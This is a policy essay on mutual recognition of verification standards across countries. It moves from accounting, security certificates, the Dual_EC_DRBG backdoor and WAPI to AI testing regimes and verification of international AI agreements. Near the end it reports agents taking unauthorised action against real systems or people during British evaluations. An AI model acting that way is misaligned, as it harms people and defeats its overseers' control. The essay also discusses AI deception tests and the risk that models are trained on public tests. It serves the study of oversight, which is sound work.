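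The boards never merged their rules, but their attempt brought the rules close enough for regulators to accept each other's. Until 2007, a foreign company with shares on an American exchange had to publish a reconciliation, which recalculated its profit under US rules. The SEC then dropped this requirement for foreign companies that follow IFRS exactly as the IASB writes it, which partly addresses the worry about companies using the rules in name only. *Relations with the US* traces the change to a road map that the SEC and the European Commission had agreed on, which led to milestones for the two boards' joint work. American companies still have to use US rules at home, and an investor comparing an American bank with a French one must allow for the difference in how they count bad loans.

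### Security certificates that counted for less

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the United States, Canada and several European countries ran their own schemes for testing the security of computer products. A company that wanted to sell a firewall to all these governments might have to pay for similar tests several times. The countries merged their criteria into one set, the Common Criteria, in 1996. Under a May 2000 arrangement, member countries accepted each other's certificates up to the fourth of seven assurance levels.

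These levels, called EALs, measure how closely a laboratory has examined a product. At EAL 2 the laboratory tests the product and looks at the outline of its design. At EAL 4 it also studies the detailed design and the source code. A high level shows that the product meets its specification, which may not cover the attacks that matter. Windows 2000 reached EAL 4 in 2002 against a specification that assumed its users were not hostile, although many customers connected it to the internet.

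Manufacturers usually choose and pay the laboratories, which national agencies supervise. At the higher levels much depends on the tester's judgement, so an EAL 4 certificate could represent more work in one country than in another. *IEC 15408* mentions criticism that no permanently staffed body monitored whether members complied. The evaluations were also so slow that a new version of a product could be on sale before the old one was certified.

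In September 2014 the members cut back what they would recognise. BSI, the German cybersecurity agency, sets out the new limits in *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*. Members now accept ordinary certificates only up to EAL 2. They accept deeper evaluations if the product meets a "collaborative protection profile", a detailed specification that governments, laboratories and manufacturers write together for one type of product.

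A manufacturer with an EAL 4 certificate may therefore have to repeat work to satisfy a government abroad. A smaller group of European countries continued to accept each other's certificates at EAL 4, and at higher levels for smart cards. Those countries had worked closely together and checked each other's schemes for the higher levels, which suggests that the wider group doubted the testers more than the criteria.

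The arrangement has survived in its narrower form. Cyprus joined in August 2025 as a member that accepts certificates without issuing its own, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025). Governments kept recognising each other's certificates for basic checks and for tests they had specified together in detail, but stopped where they would have had to rely on a foreign tester's judgement. AI regulators could copy this, but the detailed public tests that are easiest for other countries to recognise may also be the easiest for developers to train their models on.

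### The random-number generator with a planted weakness

Computers need unpredictable numbers to make the keys that protect payments and private messages. An attacker who can predict those numbers can work out the keys without breaking the encryption. In 2006 the US standards agency NIST published a standard with four ways of generating such numbers. Kelsey (2014) confirms in *NIST VCAT Report and Dual EC DRBG* that one of the four, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA protects American communications but also spies on foreign ones.

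Dual_EC uses two published points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number is easy, but working backwards to find the number is practically impossible. The generator keeps a secret number s and repeats two steps:

1. It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the digits of the result's horizontal coordinate.
2. It multiplies P by s, and the horizontal coordinate of that result becomes the next secret number.

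Suppose the person who chose the points first picked a number e and then set P = e × Q. From one output, that person can recover the point s × Q by trying about 65,000 possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying it by e gives

e × (s × Q) = s × (e × Q) = s × P,

and the horizontal coordinate of s × P is the generator's next secret number. From then on, the person can predict everything the generator produces. Nobody else can find e, so the generator looks safe to everyone without it.

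No public evidence proves that the NSA kept such a number, but there were warnings from the start. Cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's cr.yp.to blog (2014) cites two independent studies from early 2006 that found clear flaws in the generator. In 2007, two Microsoft researchers showed publicly how someone who knew e could predict its output. NIST still kept the generator in the standard.

NIST acted only after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked secret documents. The documents indicated that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard and "became the sole editor", as quoted in Benton Institute's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards*. In September 2013 NIST advised people to stop using the random number generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft of the revised standard. NIST's reasons were its own evaluation and "the lack of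 public confidence in the algorithm", as quoted in Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* (2014).

Suppliers then had to replace the generator in products they had already sold. Route Fifty's *NIST drops crypto algorithm* (2014) reports that NIST published a list of affected products and suggested that federal agencies ask their suppliers whether they relied on the generator. Some products stayed exposed, and in 2015 the network equipment company Juniper found unauthorised code in its firewalls. Researchers discovered that someone had replaced the point Q with a different one. An intruder had apparently taken over a weakness that many people believe the NSA designed for its own use.

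NIST asked its outside advisory committee to review what had gone wrong. Kelsey, who works at NIST, told other cryptographers that the agency had many reasons to reject or change the generator. In *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), the committee advised NIST to work more openly, hire more cryptographers and be able to reject the NSA's advice. NIST (2014) listed its first changes, including an internal review of its cryptographic documents and a new process for developing and revising them.

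Starting in 2016, NIST ran its next major project, a search for encryption that quantum computers could not break, as a public contest. Outside researchers attacked the candidates, and in 2022 two researchers broke a candidate called SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had not yet standardised it, so the discovery did little damage. NIST published the first three standards from the contest in 2024. It had used open contests before Dual_EC and knew they worked.

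Trust abroad recovered more slowly. In 2018 an international standards committee rejected two encryption methods from the NSA after experts from several allied countries questioned the agency's motives.

### What an adapter can and cannot do

| Case | Who could decide | Main cause | Duration | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | Parliament | Lines built separately, then no agreement on who should pay | 1838 to 1892 | Gradual conversion without compensation |
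| Southern US railways | The railway companies | Lines built before long-distance traffic mattered | 1830s to 1886 | Joint conversion in two days |
| Colour television | National governments | Patents, protected markets and diplomacy | 1967 to 2011 in France | Digital broadcasting replaced both systems |
| Financial reporting | The SEC and the EU | Different judgements, and doubts about how others apply the rules | Merger attempted from 2002 to about 2014; differences remain | Partly similar rules and some recognition |
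| Computer security | National agencies | Uneven confidence in laboratories | Recognition narrower since 2014 | One set of criteria, with limited recognition |
| Cryptography | NIST | A probable hidden weakness from an interested party | 2006 to 2014 | Withdrawal and a more open process |

Hoists and television converters required little trust between the two sides, because a railway could see whether a car rolled safely on its new wheels and a viewer could see whether the picture came through. Adapters let both sides keep their own standard, but the cost grows with the traffic between them. They can also prolong a split, as the Great Western's three-rail track probably did by making it easier to postpone conversion.

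Reconciliation only partly overcomes differences between countries' accounting rules. A company can recalculate its profit under another country's rules because both sets of rules start from the same sales and payments. But the new figure is worthless if the sales never happened, and foreign investors rely on auditors to check that they did. In 2020 the US Congress threatened to remove Chinese companies from American stock exchanges because US inspectors could not examine their auditors' work, a dispute that better accounting rules would not have settled. China granted access in 2022.

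A government that distrusts the laboratory behind a security certificate has no simple technical workaround. It can repeat the tests, send its own experts to watch the laboratory, or insist on tests so exact that the laboratory has little room for judgement.

Even repeating the tests would not have exposed Dual_EC's suspected back door, because the output looks the same whether or not somebody knows e. The protection had to come earlier, when the designers chose the points P and Q. They could have published a formula that derived both points from a number nobody controlled, such as the digits of π. Anyone could then have repeated the calculation, and the designers would have had no practical way to make P a known multiple of Q.

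Software will be able to bridge some splits between AI verification standards but not others. If two labs record test results in different file formats, a short program can convert one into the other. But no program can convert a 98% score on a deception test based on an AI agent's reasoning into a score on a test based on its logged actions. A regulator used to the first test would have to find out whether the second catches the same lies, and whether the people who ran it reported the results honestly.

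The lesson about choosing constants in public could help with the second question. A lab and its critics could put sealed test cases into a common pool and use a future lottery draw to select from them, so that neither side could pick the cases that suited it. They would still have to agree on which cases belonged in the pool.

### How much five cases can support

These five cases are well known because of a public failure, a long quarrel or a dramatic ending. Standards that experts agreed on quietly, such as paper sizes, attract fewer inquiries, so these cases probably make conflict over standards look more common than it is. They also come mainly from Europe and North America, and leave out disputes such as the one over China's WAPI standard for wireless security.

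Railway gauges give the strongest evidence because many countries faced the same choice. Puffert reports that the Netherlands and the German state of Baden gave up their broad gauges in the 1850s, while their networks were still small and neighbouring countries offered valuable trade. Spain had little rail traffic with the rest of Europe until its own network had grown, and by 2001 conversion was estimated to cost $5 billion. Australia and Argentina each still had three main gauges then. The pattern suggests that a split ends sooner when through traffic is valuable, conversion is cheap, and the companies or governments that gain can pay those that lose.

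The three verification cases offer no such comparison, and each has other possible explanations. The financial crisis may have distracted the accounting boards, and the security agencies may have cut back partly to save money. Even if the three were a random sample of all verification standards, and trust in the other side's checkers was decisive in every one, they could not rule out trust being unimportant in most cases. If trust were unimportant in 63% of all such standards, the chance of drawing three in which it matters would still be (1 − 0.63)³, or about 5%.

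Five cases can still disprove a universal claim. Britain's gauges show that a respected technical inquiry does not always end a split, even when the legislature can act on its findings. Dual_EC shows that a public agency can approve a specification that outside experts have already criticised, and keep it in force for years.

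## One world standard or several that recognise each other

A company that sells one AI model in 20 countries could face 20 different tests. Governments could eliminate most of those tests by adopting an American standard, as the lab heads proposed at Evian, or by agreeing on a standard in an international body. They could also use mutual recognition, in which each region writes its own standard and accepts test results from the others.

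An American standard would have the widest reach soonest because most frontier labs are American. A US test could identify a dangerous model before anyone in any country uses it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that countries without a frontier lab must govern models built by companies they cannot license or tax. Those countries would benefit from American testing without paying for it, but they would have no say in setting the pass mark. For now, they would also have little to adopt, since no US federal law requires labs to test their models.

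An international standard could bind both American and Chinese labs, and smaller countries would help write it. World trade rules also encourage governments to base their technical regulations on international standards. But governments that want different things may agree only on wording that requires little of anyone.

Regional standards let countries keep their own laws on discrimination and free speech. They also limit the damage from a bad standard. If every country had relied on Dual_EC, whoever held its secret number could have read encrypted messages worldwide.

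But mutual recognition can remove this second advantage. Suppose three regions have separate tests, and each test has an independent 20% chance of missing a certain dangerous capability. If a lab must pass all three, the chance that the capability goes undetected is 0.8% (0.2³), compared with 20% under a single world test. Under mutual recognition, a lab needs only one pass, so it can try all three tests and use whichever it passes. The chance that at least one test misses the capability is then about 49% (1 − 0.8³). The regions can bring this back down to 20% by telling each other about failures and treating a failure in one region as a failure in all.

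### How the United States, the EU and China write standards

In the United States, private organisations write most standards, and companies do most of the work. *Small Yards, Big Tents* (Kerry, 2024) describes a system of many specialised bodies under a non-profit, the American National Standards Institute. NIST brings people together and contributes research, but is one participant among many.

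Government plays a larger part in the EU's system, because the Commission requests each harmonised standard and later approves it. But these standards are only about a fifth of the total. Industry proposes most of the others through national or European bodies, much as it does in America.

In China, the state plans standards work, though companies do most of the drafting. Under the Communist Party's overall leadership, the Standardization Administration of China directs the work and each ministry handles the sectors it regulates. Kerry warns American and European officials not to overreact to China's growing role abroad. Other participants told him that Chinese delegates are often constructive, and that attempts to game the process have mostly failed because committees reject weak proposals.

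The three also differ in the testing they require.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes most standards | Private bodies led by industry | European and national standards bodies | Companies and experts organised by ministries |
| Government's role | Takes part and advises | Requests and approves harmonised standards | Plans and supervises |
| Main AI testing rule | Voluntary federal tests before release | Developers of the most capable models must test them against attack | Many public generative AI services need a security assessment |
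| Numerical pass mark | None at federal level | None for general-purpose models | At least 90% of sampled answers acceptable |

The EU requires testing of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's main frontier AI law, which requires safety disclosures, applies only above 10²⁶. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations therefore falls under the European rules but not the Californian ones. No harmonised standard yet explains how to run the European tests. The Commission's code of practice gives the most detail, but it binds only the companies that signed it.

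China has regulated public generative AI services since 2023 and has since added rules on labelling AI content, on chatbots that imitate people and on AI agents, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Its cybersecurity standards committee published unusually exact tests in 2024, which later became a national standard. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk. Reviewers sample at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The standard is formally voluntary, but regulators rely on it when deciding whether a service may launch.

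The Chinese test shows that a government can set a pass mark, but other countries could not simply accept the result. The 31 risks it covers include discrimination and commercial secrets, which most governments care about, but they also include content that undermines "core socialist values". A model could also pass with 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000, a rate that might be acceptable for rude replies but not for instructions on making a virus.

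Strict rules in one region sometimes spread to others without any agreement. Schwab and colleagues describe a dispute over whether the EU's AI rules will spread this way. One view is that a lab can sell the same model everywhere and give the extra documents only to its European customers. The other is that many of the safety measures in the EU's code apply to the model itself, and keeping a separate model for each market costs too much. Each view could be right about different rules. A European reporting requirement would apply only in Europe, while a requirement that the model refuse certain requests might change it for everyone.

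### What middle powers do

Two surveys from 2026 compare countries, and their results look inconsistent until one sees what each counted.

Schwab and colleagues read laws, guidance, strategies and bills in 20 jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. They treated each relevant section as one provision and recorded who had to act, whether the duty was binding, and who did the checking. They also recorded when a full search found nothing. They found 136 provisions on evaluation, six of them in binding law. Only two of the six, in the EU and South Korea, require the developer of a model to evaluate it. Self-assessment appears in 90 of the 136 provisions and independent assessment in 30. Most provisions name a kind of test without saying what result would count as a failure.

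The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation whose contributors include Alibaba and Huawei, assessed 24 countries, including the United States and China. Its researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country and used the answers to grade it from S (best) to D on 22 indicators. More than 40% of the countries received an S or A for independent verification, meaning that they had "relatively stable arrangements" for it.

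The figures of 40% of countries and six provisions out of 136 differ mainly because the two sources asked different questions. The World Internet Conference gives credit for official testing programmes and for certificates that companies obtain voluntarily, whereas Schwab and colleagues separate those from legal duties. Neither method shows whether the tests are any good.

Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for mutual recognition. Even that may be an overestimate, because the indicator also covers dispute resolution and cross-border enforcement, and it counts membership of general accreditation agreements that were not written for AI.

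Middle powers that lack binding rules have found other ways to act. Britain, Japan and Canada have built the capacity to evaluate models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute tests only what companies choose to submit, and it cannot make them fix anything. Singapore and India publish test methods for others to use. Australia and the United Arab Emirates use the authority they already had as buyers of software or supervisors of banks. The Australian state of New South Wales, for example, requires its agencies to ask whether an AI system can be shut down without resisting.

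Japan's government attaches testing requirements to its purchases of generative AI. One Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". A survey of legal texts would therefore understate Japan's influence.

These methods give middle powers some control over who uses a model and how, but little over the model itself. Eleven jurisdictions in the survey have an evaluation body, but only the EU's can act on its findings. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted laws that would put duties on developers, but none has passed.

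### China's wireless security standard

In 2003 China tried to impose its own security standard, WAPI, on wireless networks. Researchers had shown in 2001 how to break WEP, the standard in general use. China planned to make WAPI compulsory for all wireless equipment sold in the country from that December, but later gave companies until June 2004.

WAPI used a secret cipher, which the Chinese government had given only to a small group of Chinese companies. To comply, a foreign chip maker would have to work with one of them, possibly a competitor, and show it details of its own products. Foreign chip makers objected to this, and American officials called it a trade barrier. Secretary of State Colin Powell and two colleagues wrote to the Chinese government in March 2004, and Intel said it would stop selling its wireless chips in China. In April, China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

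China then asked ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) to adopt WAPI as an international standard. The American-based IEEE also submitted 802.11i, its own repair for WEP. Some Chinese delegates could not get US visas in time for a meeting in Florida, and the Chinese delegation walked out of another in Frankfurt. In March 2006 the national standards bodies approved 802.11i and rejected WAPI by a wide margin. Chinese officials accused the IEEE of unfair tactics and appealed without success.

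China was right that WEP was unsafe, and its critics were right that nobody could check a secret cipher, but money and politics made it hard to settle the dispute on technical grounds. Chinese manufacturers were tired of paying to license foreign companies' technology, and Chinese officials resented a process in which they felt they had never had a fair hearing. American companies had already built their products around the IEEE's standards.

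Two later events suggest that the dispute was easier to resolve than it looked. From 2009 China allowed phones with ordinary Wi-Fi if they also supported WAPI. Apple's first iPhone for the Chinese market had no Wi-Fi, but within a year Apple was selling one that worked with both. China had published WAPI's cipher in 2006, so cryptographers everywhere could try to break it instead of taking its safety on trust. They found no serious weakness, and ISO and IEC accepted it as an international standard in 2021.

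### What international bodies and AI institutes can do

The main global standards bodies are ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. To find out how much these bodies can do for advanced AI, Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts about standards for harmful bias in large language models (*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*). The experts included people from rival organisations and from companies that use standards, because people who write standards tend to favour creating more of them.

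The interviewees agreed that the global bodies have good reputations, sound procedures and members from most of the world. But they also said that few companies adopt the standards, some groups cannot take part, the work involves disputed values, and the technology changes too quickly.

Adoption is low partly because companies have little incentive, since a language model works without meeting any standard on bias. Companies can also choose among similar documents from industry groups and government institutes. ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management, is one of the few standards that companies have begun to use.

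Bias also raises the problem of values, because discrimination law differs between countries. ISO and IEC have published a document on the sources of unwanted bias and how to measure it, but they did not write it for language models.

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that the global bodies should deal with "trailing-edge" issues, which are already well understood, and leave detailed new tests to faster organisations. The two would be formal partners, so that a company could not pick whichever was easier to satisfy. This division seems sensible, because ISO can define a false positive rate for the whole world but cannot decide how many false positives Brazil and Japan should accept. Bias is only one case, though, as Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge. Countries might agree more readily on tests for biological weapons, which almost every government wants to keep from terrorists.

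The national AI institutes are the obvious partners for such tests. In 2024, Renan Araujo, Kristina Fort and Oliver Guest studied the first three, in Britain, the United States and Japan, and found that they were technical government bodies that focused on safety but had no power to regulate. That November, ten members, including the EU, formed an international network. The members tested AI agents together in July 2025, and in February 2026 they published the practices they had agreed on for automated evaluations. The network has dropped "safety" from its name and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

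Joint tests are useful even if they aren't binding, because they show whether two institutes get the same answer from the same model. But China was not a founding member of the group that runs them. It has promoted its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, and 29 countries signed the organization's founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. The UN held its first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva the same month. More forums may bring in more countries, but they also make it easier for a government that loses an argument in one to take its proposal to another.

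### Checks that rivals need not take on trust

Friendly countries can rely on each other's laboratories, but the United States and China would each suspect the other of cheating. In the earlier game, both players get 6 if they run a safety test and 4 if neither does, while one that skips the test alone gets 8. Suppose the players are two governments, and each detects the other's cheating with probability q, early enough to stop testing too, which leaves both with 4. A government that cheats then gets an average of 8(1 − q) + 4q = 8 − 4q, which is less than 6 only if q is above one half. So in this example, an agreement can last if each side would catch the other more than half the time.

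The trouble is that the evidence of compliance is itself secret. A government that let foreign inspectors examine its best model might be handing them the model. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report, propose a way round this that relies on a neutral data centre, which both countries would build and guard together:

1. The country under inspection runs its AI in its own data centre. Trusted hardware there records a digital fingerprint of the model, code and data.
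2. The country sends the same material to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
3. The neutral data centre confirms that the material matches the fingerprint, so nobody can substitute a safer model.
4. The other country supplies its own secret tests, also encrypted.
5. The neutral data centre runs the tests and releases only the result.

Neither country sees the other's secrets. Each could bring its own tests, but they would have to agree on what a bad result means. They would also need a way to show that a test was not a program for extracting secrets. Harack and colleagues suggest public methods for evaluating the evaluations, but accept that these may never be perfect.

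They judged several kinds of agreement on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for instance that militaries will use AI for their most sensitive work.

| Agreement | Verifiable now? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared project | Yes | Yes |
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | The same |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies in computer systems | No | Perhaps |
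| Regulate what data centres compute | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Hardly | To a limited extent |

In a RAND working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) reach similar conclusions about projects that use thousands of advanced chips for months. They describe six ways to catch a violation: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying.

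If each of these six methods had an independent 40% chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.6⁶). But they may not be independent. A government that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and probably makes spying harder too. If that left only the three technical methods, the chance of catching a violation would fall to 78%. Baker and colleagues say those three could be circumvented until much more research is done, while the methods that depend on people are nearly ready.

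Both reports give reason for cautious optimism about data centres, but little reason for optimism about anything smaller or more mobile. Baker and colleagues note that proving a country obeys a rule does not show that the rule is good.

### What the United States and China said in autumn 2026

The United States and China are still far from agreements of this kind. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange in November. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

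The American and Chinese announcements gave the new channel different names. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese text called it an "AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", but *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, used "artificial intelligence". The difference could matter if an official had to decide whether a fault in an ordinary chatbot was an incident worth reporting, and neither government's announcement defined "incident".

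Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on minimum guardrails, but that Washington had tightened limits on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting.

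Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the most specific claim a day later. He told CNBC the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

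A written agreement would have forced them to define "involved." It could mean that a person approves every strike, or that a person chooses a list of targets in the morning and lets the system work through it. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi did put a narrower promise in writing, that humans would keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding also concerns AI in weapons, where Harack and colleagues think verification is hardest. The two countries would have a better chance of checking each other if they began with the incident channel, by agreeing on a definition and a deadline for reports.

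### What mutual recognition would need

Mutual recognition between the EU and South Korea looks more practical, since both already require some developers to evaluate their models. Regulators would first have to find out whether their tests are comparable, which they could do by running both on the same 40 models. Suppose 30 models pass each test, but only 24 pass both. If the EU accepted Korean results, it would be accepting six models that failed the European test, a fifth of those that passed the Korean one, even though the two tests have the same pass rate. The regulators could then examine those six and decide whether to change a test, require an extra one or accept the difference.

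They would also have to trust each other's laboratories, which takes longer. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed in principle to accept each other's inspections of drug factories, but for years American officials were not satisfied that all the European inspectors met their standard. In 2014 they began observing how European countries audited their own inspectorates. The US Food and Drug Administration recognised the first eight countries in 2017 and the last in 2019. AI regulators could build trust faster by testing each other's laboratories on models with planted faults, as an overseer might test private verifiers.

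Laboratories that test AI models must also be able to contain them. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases, across ten evaluation runs, in which agents took unauthorised action against real systems or people. A government would want to know about a foreign laboratory's safeguards before letting it test a domestic company's models.

Finally, a country needs a way to withdraw from part of an agreement without ending the rest. The 1998 agreement had separate annexes for different kinds of product. When American officials would not accept European laboratories' tests of electrical safety, the EU suspended that annex in 2003 and kept the one on telecommunications equipment. The members of the Common Criteria likewise narrowed what they recognised instead of leaving. An AI agreement could let a regulator immediately suspend one laboratory or one type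 of test, and give developers perhaps 90 days to have their models retested elsewhere. The regulator can use that power only if other testers are available, so even a small country that relies on foreign certificates would be wise to keep some of its own.
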